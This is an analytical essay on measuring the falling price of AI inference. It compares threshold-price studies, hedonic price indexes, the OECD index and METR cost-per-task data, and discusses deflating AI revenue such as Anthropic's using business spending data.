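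Costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for game puzzles, which was slower than average, and by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics, which was faster. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), the cost of reaching a given level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

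The decline in cost also slows with time after a model first reaches a score, from 66 percent a quarter (75-fold a year) at first to 32 percent a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competition and better technology soon remove.

This slowdown helps explain an odd result in the earlier work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. Epoch AI had seen a similar pattern in 2025. The highest scores are also the newest, so the difference may reflect how recently models first reached each score rather than how hard the tasks are. If so, the fall in cost for today's highest scores should slow too, and it would be a mistake to project a 31-fold annual fall for several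 years.

In Emberson and Roodman's best-known example, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The published figure for the fall is 725-fold, though the rounded prices give 750. This is far from typical, since costs falling 13-fold a year would fall only about 47-fold in 18 months. Even if the price of a newly reached performance level fell 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter after two years, with the log rate slowing steadily in between, that level would be only about 135 times cheaper after 18 months.

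The 30-cent figure is probably for o3-mini, although Roodman and Bye call the model o3. They date its release to January 31, 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and the full o3 in April. If the figure is for o3, the same fall took about three months less.

No one has yet independently tested the 13-fold rate. Zhu also calculated costs per task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, too few to confirm or contradict the rate.

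### Electricity, batteries, DNA and computing

Roodman and Bye describe AI's price as falling four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity. These are ratios of log rates, so batteries took about 18 years to get as much cheaper as AI does in one. The battery figure is consistent with TechSpot's report that battery prices fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024. That is a log rate of 0.14 a year, and AI's rate of 2.56 is about 18 times as high.

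| Technology | Years to become 13 times cheaper | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI, at a fixed score | 1 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% |
| Computing | 6 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity | 54 | 5% |

The computing data cover about 60 years and end in 2001, and the electricity data cover the century to 1973. The AI measurements begin in 2023, though Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. A few early years of AI can't fairly be compared with a whole century of electricity. Compared with Nordhaus's rate for computing from 1990 to 2002, AI's rate is about four and a half times as high, instead of six.

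A bigger problem is that histories of electricity and battery prices usually average over what producers sold, while the threshold price is the lowest price available for a given level of performance, whether or not many people pay it. Suppose 100 customers each pay $1 for an answer, then a new model offers equally good answers for 10 cents and 20 of them switch. The threshold price has fallen by 90 percent, but the average price paid has fallen only to 82 cents. If the other 80 have moved to a better model that also costs $1, they have gained too, but the 90 percent figure doesn't measure how much.

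For this reason, Zhu describes threshold studies as measuring an efficiency frontier, and the 13-fold rate can't be used to deflate AI revenue. Indexes that cover the whole market fall much more slowly. Zhu's own index falls by 0.51 a year in logs, close to the rate for computing in the 1990s, so by that measure the decline in AI prices is not unprecedented.

The threshold measure supports the claim that a buyer who needs a fixed level of performance, and who will switch to any model that provides it, has seen costs fall faster than buyers of the other four technologies did on average. This holds even for levels that are two years old, where costs fell 4.7-fold a year, about two and a half times the rate for DNA sequencing on a log scale. The exact multiples are much less reliable. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and for how that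 cost compares with other technologies. They believe their numbers are reasonably representative but not exact.

### What could make the fall look too fast

The method uses the price of the cheapest model that passes a test, so it is very sensitive to cheap models whose scores overstate their ability. Contamination, in which a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training text, can inflate scores in this way. Zhu checked nine widely used benchmarks and found that on six of them, models of equal estimated ability scored differently depending on when they came out. That pattern is consistent with contamination but does not prove it. If newer models have inflated scores on old tests, part of the measured price fall is not real.

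Developers can also tune a model to do well on the kinds of question that benchmarks contain, and a cheap model's performance can be uneven across benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data for December 2024, Phi 4 matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond at 12 cents per million tokens but fell short of the original GPT-4's 86 percent on MMLU. The cheapest model to reach 86 percent at that time cost $2.19, so the price of "GPT-4's level" was 18 times as high on MMLU as on GPQA Diamond. Two months later, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 86 percent for 18 cents, and most of the gap disappeared. Prices measured this way exclude any model that misses the threshold, even by one point.

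All three studies used several benchmarks, which guards against a flaw in any one test but not against models being trained for tests in general. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest how much this could matter, since the price falls they measured were smaller by almost a factor of two when they included models off the frontier. They think many of those models are built for other goals, such as speed or abilities these benchmarks don't cover, and they do not conclude that AI as a whole is improving more slowly. That is reasonable, but it also means the frontier rate applies to buyers whose needs resemble the benchmark tasks.

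Investors' money may be holding prices down as well. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have been able to run large losses, and suggested that adding those losses back would make the curve much flatter. Subsidies, like discounts on computers, distort the trend only if they change over time. Suppose sellers at first charged twice what an answer cost them, and three years later charged a tenth of what it cost. This extreme change would account for a 20-fold fall in price. At 13-fold a year, the total fall over three years is about 2,200-fold, so lower costs would account for the remaining 110-fold, or 4.8-fold a year. Subsidies could therefore explain a good deal of the annual rate, but not most of the fall.

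Prices for open-weight models help show whether the declines come from companies selling below cost. Many companies host the same model, so one that sells at a loss has little prospect of raising its price later. These prices fell 4.6- and 4.7-fold a year, which is slower than Emberson and Roodman's average but still very fast. Some hosts can also cover losses with investors' money, however, so the check is only partial. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a listed price of zero, which they took to be promotional offers.

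The analysis also uses only the lowest price for each model, partly because the archived pages list no others and partly because sellers charge more for faster answers, so the lowest price is a better guide to the minimum cost of running the model. Someone who needs quick replies will pay more, and that premium may not fall as fast as the lowest price.

Some prices in the data rose, generally because a cheap host had stopped offering an old model. Gundlach and colleagues excluded these increases because the technology had not got worse. That is the right decision for a study of technical progress, but a company that had built a product on the old model would have had to pay the higher price or switch to another model. The threshold price includes neither the increase nor the cost of switching.

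## Price indexes for the whole AI market and the cost of a finished task

Unlike a threshold price, an index for the whole market must include the models that customers keep buying at higher prices. It therefore needs a measure of quality for hundreds of models that have not all taken the same tests.

### Grading models that sat different exams

Zhu built an index of this kind and published its latest version in November 2026. It covers text and code models that customers reach through a programming interface, and leaves out chatbot subscriptions. The data include 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived copies of pricing web pages. Each price combines the rates for text sent to the model and text returned, weighted three to one.

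The quality measure comes from 4,605 scores that 782 models earned on 64 benchmarks. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

log-odds of score = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + error

Discrimination is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. GPQA Diamond sets the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. A model with a capability of 0 should score 50 percent on it, and a model with a capability of 1 should score 73 percent. On a benchmark with the same discrimination but a difficulty of 2, the second model should score 27 percent. Ten benchmarks, called anchors, have enough scores from both before and after July 2024 to put old and new models on one scale.

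Capability then takes the place of memory and clock speed in a time-dummy regression:

log price = constant + gradient × capability + month effect

Zhu runs the regression on a 13-month window of prices, keeps the price change between the last two months, then moves the window forward a month and repeats. Zhu then chains these monthly changes into an index. Moving the window lets the price of capability vary over time. In the main version, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.2 times as much in the first window and 1.6 times as much in the last.

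### A fall that came entirely from better models

From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40 percent. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.11 to 0.89, or 10 to 59 percent a year. Matched-model indexes of the same market fell by 0.07.

The regression also splits the change into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − gradient × change in average capability

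The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by about one and a half standard deviations over the 18 months, and at the market's price for capability that was worth 0.58 a year. The sum is 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51. So the typical model on sale became slightly more expensive and much better. (It is a coincidence that 0.07 appears twice. The prices of individual models drifted down by that much, while the average rose because the selection changed.)

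A matched-model index misses nearly all of this, for the same reason that the official microprocessor index was probably too flat after 2009. According to Zhu, the American consumer price index still tracks software with matched models and no hedonic adjustment.

### Why the rate runs from 0.34 to 0.89

Capability is an estimate, and noise in an estimate flattens a regression line. If the line is too flat, capability looks cheaper than it is and the index gives too little credit for improvement. Zhu tried three ways of dealing with the noise, each with all ten anchors and again without six suspect ones:

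| Treatment of error in capability | All ten anchors | Without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main version) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The main version draws 20 plausible values of each model's capability from the range consistent with its scores, and combines the results. Because the draws don't use prices, they add scatter unrelated to price, which shrinks the gradient to about three-fifths of what the best estimates give. Regression calibration instead pulls the least precise estimates toward the average for models that appeared in the same month. Zhu does not know which treatment is right, but the main version is biased toward a slow decline, so 0.51 is probably too low if the anchors are sound.

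They may not be. The six suspect anchors are the benchmarks that showed possible signs of contamination. Dropping them hardly changes the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it lowers the rate under the third treatment from 0.89 to 0.38.

A price index depends on the distances between models, which a ranking doesn't measure. Suppose two models on sale in the same month cost $1 and $2 and are one unit apart on a capability scale. Each unit of capability then doubles the price, so if the average model improves by one unit and list prices stay the same, the quality-adjusted price halves. If the scale is revised so that the models are two units apart, in the same order, each unit multiplies the price by only 1.41, and a one-unit improvement at constant prices counts as a fall of 29 percent.

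In all six central estimates, prices fall about 5 to 12 times as fast as in the matched-model indexes, so the finding of a faster fall is fairly secure. The size of the fall is uncertain, because the central estimates range from 29 to 59 percent a year and two of the six intervals include no fall.

### Three big steps, then seven flat months

Three months account for more than 60 percent of the index's total decline. It fell by 0.23 in September 2025, 0.15 in February and 0.10 in May. Almost all of the decline in each of those months came from new models. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5, accounts for 43 percent of the September decline, and DeepSeek-R1, a cheap reasoning model from China, accounts for 34 percent of the February one. Starting the series a month later, after the February decline, lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

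The whole decline happened in 2025. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. The index moves in steps, so some quiet periods are expected, but that does not fully explain this one. Even without its three big steps, the index fell by 0.33 over the other eight months of 2025. At that pace, it would have fallen by 0.29 in the first seven months of 2026. The flatter gradient probably contributed, because each further gain in capability lowered the index by less as capability became cheaper.

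The annual rate also depends on the end date. Including August 2026 raises it to 0.73, the headline figure in the paper's first version. Zhu later dropped the month because its prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and only 9 of July's 295 listings carried over. The 203 models with prices in both months had a median change of zero, so most of the August drop came from changing the source. Zhu made the decision after seeing the result and overrode a rule set in advance, but it looks correct. It does mean that the index misses the most recent releases. A new model can take a month to enter the data, so GPT-5.6 Luna, the model featured in Emberson and Roodman's example, may have arrived just too late to be included.

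### Weights, and the index's own cheapest edge

The index is unweighted because no public source records spending by model over the whole period. Zhu could check the effect of weighting only for 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter in 2025. Among those, the quality-adjusted price fell 7-fold a year without weights and 21-fold a year with each model weighted by its share of tokens (1.94 and 3.07 in logs). Both falls are much faster than the headline 1.7-fold.

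The check covers too few models, all from a single marketplace, to replace the main estimate. Token shares also give cheap models more weight than spending shares would, and a revenue deflator requires spending shares. Still, the check raises a serious concern that 0.51 may understate the price decline for the models people were choosing, at least in 2025.

In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token among models better than the January 2025 median fell by 0.46 a year in logs. Among models better than three-quarters of that month's models, it fell by 0.84. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold annual decline is 2.56 in logs. All three figures track the lowest prices, so the two studies can't disagree only because Zhu covers the whole market. Zhu's thresholds are fixed at early-2025 levels, which several models had already passed, whereas the 13-fold rate includes the steep price cuts that follow when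 a model first reaches a score. The 13-fold rate also accounts for the number of tokens used.

### The OECD's index

The OECD's price index in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) fell by about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025. That is 0.88 a year in logs, near the top of Zhu's range. The OECD's period ends in the month that Zhu's begins, and it includes the steep price cuts that followed the launch of GPT-4. The OECD's index also covers models that handle images and sound, and combines the different types of model using a scenario for demand.

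Each type of model has its own quality measure, described in the OECD's *AIKoD data*. For text models, it is a weighted average of several scores. For image generators, it is a rating from Artificial Analysis, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For models that transcribe speech, it is one minus the share of words they get wrong. A model that cuts its error rate from 10 percent to 5 therefore goes from 0.90 to 0.95, a gain of less than 6 percent, though someone correcting the transcript would find half as many mistakes. Neither number is the true change in quality. Zhu's regression uses market prices to estimate how much a given improvement is worth, which is an advantage over any fixed formula.

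### Dividing a price by a score

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler method in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft. They took the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026 and divided each by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. They fitted a trend to 19 of the models, giving a quarter of the normal weight to six that launched at premium prices. Unadjusted prices fell by 24.5 percent a year, with an interval from a 46 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. Prices adjusted for capability fell by 38.5 percent a year.

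The trouble is the division. The capabilities index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130 points and GPT-5 150, and its makers could have added 100 to every score without changing the order of the models or the gaps between them. Like degrees Celsius, the points have no natural zero, so it makes no sense to call a model with 150 points 15 percent better than one with 130. But dividing a price by the score does exactly that. Rerunning the regression on the data in the draft's appendix, with only the zero moved, gives these trends:

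| Where the zero is | Adjusted fall per year |
|---|---|
| Lower, so that GPT-4's score doubles | 33% |
| As in the draft | 38.5% |
| Higher, so that GPT-4's score halves | 46% |
| Higher still, so that GPT-4 keeps a tenth of its score | 62% |

The size of the adjusted price fall depends on where the score scale's zero is set. If zero is far enough down, the adjustment disappears and the fall returns to 24.5 percent, but the fall has no upper limit as zero approaches GPT-4's score from below. A hedonic regression avoids this problem because adding a constant to every score changes only the regression's intercept, not the month effects.

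The scores are also in doubt. Dividing a model's unadjusted index value by its adjusted one gives its score relative to GPT-4's. A score of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet implies 96 for GPT-4, but a score of 150 for GPT-5 implies 86. The draft also dates GPT-5 to January 2026, although Zhu's data include September 2025 prices for its smaller versions.

The dollar figures only partly fit the trends. Bontadini and colleagues report that the price of a million tokens fell from $45 to $21 over the three years, or to about $8 after adjustment. The unadjusted trend, a fall of 24.5 percent a year, would take $45 to $19, which is close to the reported $21. The adjusted trend, a fall of 38.5 percent a year, would take it to $10.50, and reaching $8 would require a fall of 44 percent a year. The two end prices seem to belong to different models. GPT-5.4 Pro cost $21, or $11.30 after adjustment, while $8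 is close to the adjusted price of Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $15 before adjustment. Neither model's prices lie on the trend lines, which end at about $9 unadjusted and $5 adjusted. The lines start at $21 rather than $45 because GPT-4 was unusually expensive.

So the closeness of 38.5 percent to Zhu's 40 percent means little. Bontadini and colleagues also excluded DeepSeek-R1 from the trend as a one-off shock from a new competitor, whereas that model produced a third of one of the largest steps in Zhu's index. A revenue deflator should include it, since customers could buy it at that price. These problems do not undermine the approach of counting better models as a price cut, which the draft presents as a proof of concept.

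Unadjusted prices depend even more on which models one compares. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into three tiers and found that prices per token fell by about 47 percent a year for the cheapest tier and 36 percent for the middle one, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. However, Du defines the tiers by price, so a flagship whose price falls far enough no longer counts as a flagship, and the classification hides some of the decline.

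### When the bill and the token price part ways

Customers want a finished job, and its cost can fall even when the price per token rises. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, needed about 5 million. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost fell by roughly two-thirds, which implies that each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much. A per-token price index would therefore have shown an increase for someone who switched from o4-mini to GPT-5.2.

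A finished task can also cost more when a newer model reasons at greater length about the same question. Zhu tried to account for both price and token use in one index by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it uses on a standard set of tasks. Three variants of the calculation gave annual log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and every interval included zero. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the first version of the paper.

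The token counts are the weak point because Artificial Analysis measured them only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply each model's count to all earlier months. About two-thirds of the observations therefore use a count measured later, and the index can't reflect any change in how many tokens a model used over its life.

Emberson and Roodman's steep decline is consistent with this result because they tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's index tracks models in general as they are released. A company that tests every new release and lowers the reasoning setting when it can may get something like the 13-fold fall, while one that leaves its software on the default settings of a mid-priced model may see a much smaller fall. Zhu's data are too sparse to estimate how much smaller.

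### Ord's argument that inference will stay expensive

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has argued that recent AI progress brings a lasting rise in running costs. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and a grader rewards it for success. As Epoch AI restates it, this training improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but to get the benefit it must also pay for the longer outputs every time somebody uses the model.

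Ord adds that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer outputs. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME problems, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more training compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Since training produced roughly half the gain, matching the full gain from inference would take two such increases, or 10,000 times more training compute (100 × 100).

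In its reply, Epoch AI accepts much of this. Harder tasks often need more steps, and the first model to manage one may be very expensive to run. Epoch AI disagrees about how long that lasts. Costs fall as developers train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and find ways to produce each token with less computing, and as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that reaching a fixed capability gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. At those rates, if rebuilding a complicated piece of software cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the same job would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

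It also gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. The charts have no numbers on their horizontal axes and few points to read a slope from, and a better training method can change the slope. These objections seem right, but they matter less for prices, because the fall in cost at a fixed capability does not depend on the 10,000-fold figure.

Both sides can be correct, because Ord is describing the cost of the newest model at release and Epoch AI is describing the cost of the same ability a year or two later. Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns in one dataset, where the price of a given score fell while the cost of running the best model rose. Which pattern matters more depends on whether a customer can wait. A firm that sorts invoices can wait and gain from every price cut, but a firm that competes to have the best software may have to keep paying launch prices. According to the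 reply, its own rate may be too fast, since small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in use, and there may also be a size below which a model can't be a competent general agent.

### The cost next to a person's wage

A rising bill may also mean only that AI is doing bigger jobs. Suppose this year's model costs $2 to do a job that takes a person one hour, and next year's costs $16 to do a job that takes a person eight hours. The cost per job has risen eightfold, but if the person charges $100 an hour, each model costs 2 percent as much as the person.

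METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, publishes data that allow this comparison. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The cost of each run is the number of tokens used multiplied by their price on OpenRouter. For successful runs on tasks close to a model's horizon, the typical cost is about 3 percent of the cost of having a person do the same task. That share has not trended upward as horizons have grown from minutes to hours.

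The length of task that models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and a spending limit makes little difference to that pace, even at 1/32 of the human cost.

Ord used METR's data and reached the opposite conclusion, finding moderate evidence that the cost of an hour's worth of AI work was rising exponentially. He divided the budget per task at which a model's horizon stops growing by the horizon. But that budget has to be large enough for the longest tasks the model ever completes, which take people much longer than the horizon. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, while its typical success on tasks of that length cost $1.29. Ord's figures also use o1's particularly high token prices for o3 and GPT-5, two of the newest models, and the evidence against him on this point is strong.

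The 3 percent figure also understates the cost of AI in other ways. It counts only successes, and a model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. If failures cost as much as successes and a second try is as likely to work as the first, the cost per finished job is about 6 percent of a person's. Someone must also check for failures. If checking each attempt takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the job, checking two attempts adds another 20 percent of the person's cost, which is more than the AI itself costs. METR's tasks also have clear goals and answers that a computer or a person can check, unlike much ordinary work. These problems affect the level of the ratio more than its trend, so they don't support the claim that AI is getting more expensive relative to people.

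### What each measure holds constant

The rates below differ mainly because they answer different questions. "Times cheaper" means per year.

| Measure | What it holds constant | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average list price per token (Zhu) | Nothing | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | Up 7% a year |
| Matched-model index (Zhu) | The individual model | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 1.07 times cheaper |
| Launch prices of leading models (Bontadini and colleagues) | Nothing | Mar 2023–Mar 2026 | 1.3 times cheaper |
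| The same, divided by a score (Bontadini and colleagues) | Points on a scale with an arbitrary zero | Mar 2023–Mar 2026 | 1.6 times cheaper |
| Hedonic index per token (Zhu) | Estimated capability, across all models with scores | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 1.7 times cheaper (1.4 to 2.4 across versions) |
| OECD index (André and colleagues) | Quality scores for text, image and sound models | Mar 2023–Jan 2025 | 2.4 times cheaper |
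| Threshold price per token (Epoch AI) | A benchmark score | To early 2025 | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
| Cost of running a benchmark (Gundlach and colleagues) | A benchmark score, counting tokens used | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Cheapest route to a score (Emberson and Roodman) | A benchmark score, counting tokens and settings | 2023–2026 | 13 times cheaper |
| Hedonic index per task (Zhu) | Estimated capability and a standard set of tasks | Apr 2025–Jul 2026 | No clear change |
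| Cost of running the best model (Gundlach and colleagues) | The set of questions, but not the score | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 3 to 18 times more expensive |
| AI cost as a share of human cost (METR data) | The human labor that the task would take | Successive leading models | About 3%, with no upward trend |

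## Turning AI revenue into AI use

Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion a year later, about 12.3 times as much. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports these figures from the company's filing for a public share offering. As with computers, dividing the change in revenue by the change in price gives the change in quantity. It is harder to decide which revenue to count and which of the published price declines describes what customers bought.

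### Choosing the revenue

The national accounts have a series for computers but none for AI. Bontadini and colleagues explain that the accounts include AI in software, computing equipment and data. When a firm rents AI through the cloud, the accounts treat at least part of the payment as a running cost rather than an investment. An estimate of AI use therefore has to start from what sellers report or what buyers pay.

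Sellers report revenue in two forms. Recognized revenue is what a company earned over a past period, and annualized revenue scales up a recent month or so to a full year. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026, nearly ninefold. Its recognized revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion. Comparing the $80 billion with the $4.6 billion would give 17-fold growth, about twice the growth in annualized revenue, because it mixes the two forms.

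A price index should also cover the same products as the spending it is used to adjust. Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, tracks its customers' spending on AI. *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, published by Ramp, reports that their average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. But businesses' monthly spending on AI as a whole only quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026 (Ramp, 2026). A price index for tokens is not suitable for adjusting this broader total, which includes other AI products.

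The same dollar can also count as revenue for several companies. Suppose a programmer pays $100 for a coding application, and its maker spends $60 of that on Anthropic's model through a cloud platform, which keeps a $10 fee. The application maker reports $100, Anthropic may report $60 and the platform $10, for a total of $170. One solution is to count only what final customers pay. Another is to count only the model makers' sales, which matches token prices better because the other $40 paid for the application.

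Even then, the model makers' figures are not directly comparable. *Anthropic, First Read* (Collins, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing records sales through cloud platforms in full. OpenAI does not record them this way. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces (Tunguz, 2026, *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*). If the platforms kept 20 percent of those sales, Anthropic's revenue would be about 10 percent lower under OpenAI's method. The growth rate would change only if the platforms' share of sales changed, so this error matters much less than the choice of deflator.

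### Dividing by three different prices

Here is what three of the published rates do to a tenfold rise in revenue, and to Anthropic's.

| Deflator | Fall in price per year | Quantity if revenue grows 10-fold | Quantity for Anthropic, Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 times | 12.3 times |
| Matched-model index | 7% | 10.7 times | 13 times |
| Hedonic index | 40% | 16.7 times | 20 times |
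| Threshold price | 92% (13-fold) | 130 times | 160 times |

The first two deflators come from Zhu. The hedonic one is the best available match for models sold by the token, but it is imprecise. Zhu's central estimates of the price decline range from 29 to 59 percent a year, so tenfold revenue growth in one year would mean 14-fold to 24-fold growth in quantity.

A deflator should also cover the same dates as the revenue. Zhu's index fell in 2025 and was roughly flat from January to July 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, so the quantity rose by about the same factor. Applying the average price decline of 40 percent a year would give 2.8-fold. The 20-fold figure in the table has the same weakness, because it assumes that the average rate held over a year in which prices moved in steps.

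The threshold price misleads for a different reason, which is that firms may not buy the cheaper model it tracks. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 a month on the best model available, at $10 per million tokens, and gets 100 million tokens. A year later a small model does as well for 77 cents per million. The firm instead moves to the newest model, which also costs $10, so it still gets 100 million tokens, but of better quality. Dividing its spending by the threshold price gives 1,300 million tokens of the old quality. The firm could have bought that many, but perhaps it had no use for 13 times as much work of last year's quality.

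Most of the money goes to the newest and most expensive models. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that frontier models, such as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, took 69.5 percent of spending among Ramp's customers in October 2026. If the price of frontier models fell by Zhu's 40 percent a year and the price of everything else fell 13-fold, an index weighted by spending would fall by about 68 percent a year, and tenfold revenue growth would mean 31-fold growth in quantity. Even with this generous assumption about the cheaper models, the result is less than a quarter of the 130-fold figure.

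### What businesses paid in 2026

The prices customers pay are better evidence than list prices, and two published series track them. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) compares their falls up to late October. Ramp's series, which covers its customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen 48 percent from a late-February peak of $1.22 per million tokens. An index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54 percent from a late-May peak of $2.07. Ramp's price then fell another 21 percent in a month, as Kharazian reported on November 11.

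Both falls look larger because they start from a peak, and part of the decline since the spring reverses a temporary rise. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that Anthropic's average price jumped when it launched Fable 5 in March, that OpenAI's jumped when it launched Sol in July, and that both later fell back gradually.

The two series also cover different markets. Silicon Data's includes more than 400 models, according to Salas's *LLM Token Expenditure Index*. Salas describes it as weighted by spending, whereas Phillips describes it as weighted by volume. If half of all tokens cost $2 and half cost 50 cents, the average price is $1.25 weighted by volume and $1.70 weighted by spending. Only the volume-weighted average gives total spending when multiplied by the number of tokens.

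### List-price cuts and cheaper models

Neither series is a quality-adjusted price index. An average price per token falls when sellers cut their prices, but it also falls when customers move to cheaper models, and a deflator should count only the price cuts.

Suppose a firm spends $100 on 80 million tokens, half from a model that costs $2 per million and half from one that costs 50 cents. The average price is $1.25 per million. If both sellers cut their prices by 20 percent, the average falls to $1, and the same $100 buys 100 million tokens, 25 percent more from each model. Suppose instead that prices stay the same and the firm shifts its work until only a third of its tokens come from the expensive model. The average again falls to $1, and the firm again gets 100 million tokens. But its real quantity of AI has not grown, because it still buys $100 worth at unchanged prices.

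Firms can lower their price per token by switching models, even when list prices don't change. Ramp reports that, at the rates its customers actually paid, $1,000 bought 704 million tokens from GPT-5.5 or 14,567 million from the much smaller GPT-5 nano. A firm that moved all its work from the first to the second would cut its price per token by 95 percent. Some employers have begun to steer their staff toward cheaper models. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a software company with more than 10,000 people whose coding tool defaults to Anthropic's mid-range model, Sonnet. Developers who prefer Opus have to select it again every time they open the tool.

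Sellers also cut prices. OpenAI had lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its small models, by 80 percent since its launch, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. Roytburg reports that between August 1 and early September, the average price Ramp's customers paid fell by 38 percent at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and by 22 percent at Anthropic, to 90 cents.

Ramp's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in the average price came from customers moving away from frontier models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the frontier share of tokens fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in early September. In September those models accounted for about 68 percent of spending, so a frontier token cost, on average, about 2.6 times as much as a token from other models. At that ratio, the shift lowers the average price by about 7 percent. The rest of the fall must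 have come from price cuts, switching between models of the same class, or discounts on repeated text.

Those discounts apply to cached input, text that a model has already processed and can reuse. Tunguz puts the discount at up to 90 percent. Suppose an AI agent consults the same 100,000-token file at each of ten steps. Without caching, the customer pays the full rate for all million tokens. If caching cuts the rate to a tenth for every reading after the first, the average price falls by 81 percent. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that longer agent sessions were lowering average prices in this way. The saving is a real price cut for a firm that already ran such sessions and then began to cache them. But when a firm switches from short questions to agents, its average price falls because more of the tokens it buys are the cheapest kind.

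Another reason for the decline, according to Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, is that customers are moving to open-weight models. That can't explain the fall in Ramp's series, which excludes purchases of those models. Ramp counts only 3.6 percent of the businesses on its platform as users of open-weight models, and the true share is probably lower because Ramp includes any firm that buys through a service offering them.

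Anthropic's amended filing comes closest to isolating the effect of price cuts. New model prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). If that is the whole effect on third-quarter sales, those sales would have been $17.6 billion at the old prices, and the average price cut was 3.4 percent. On that assumption, quantity grew by 52 percent over the quarter and revenue by 47 percent. Even if the cuts applied only to the second half of the quarter, they would average about 7 percent. The 22 percent fall in what Ramp's customers paid Anthropic therefore probably came more from switching and caching than from lower prices for the same thing, though Ramp's customers may not be typical of Anthropic's.

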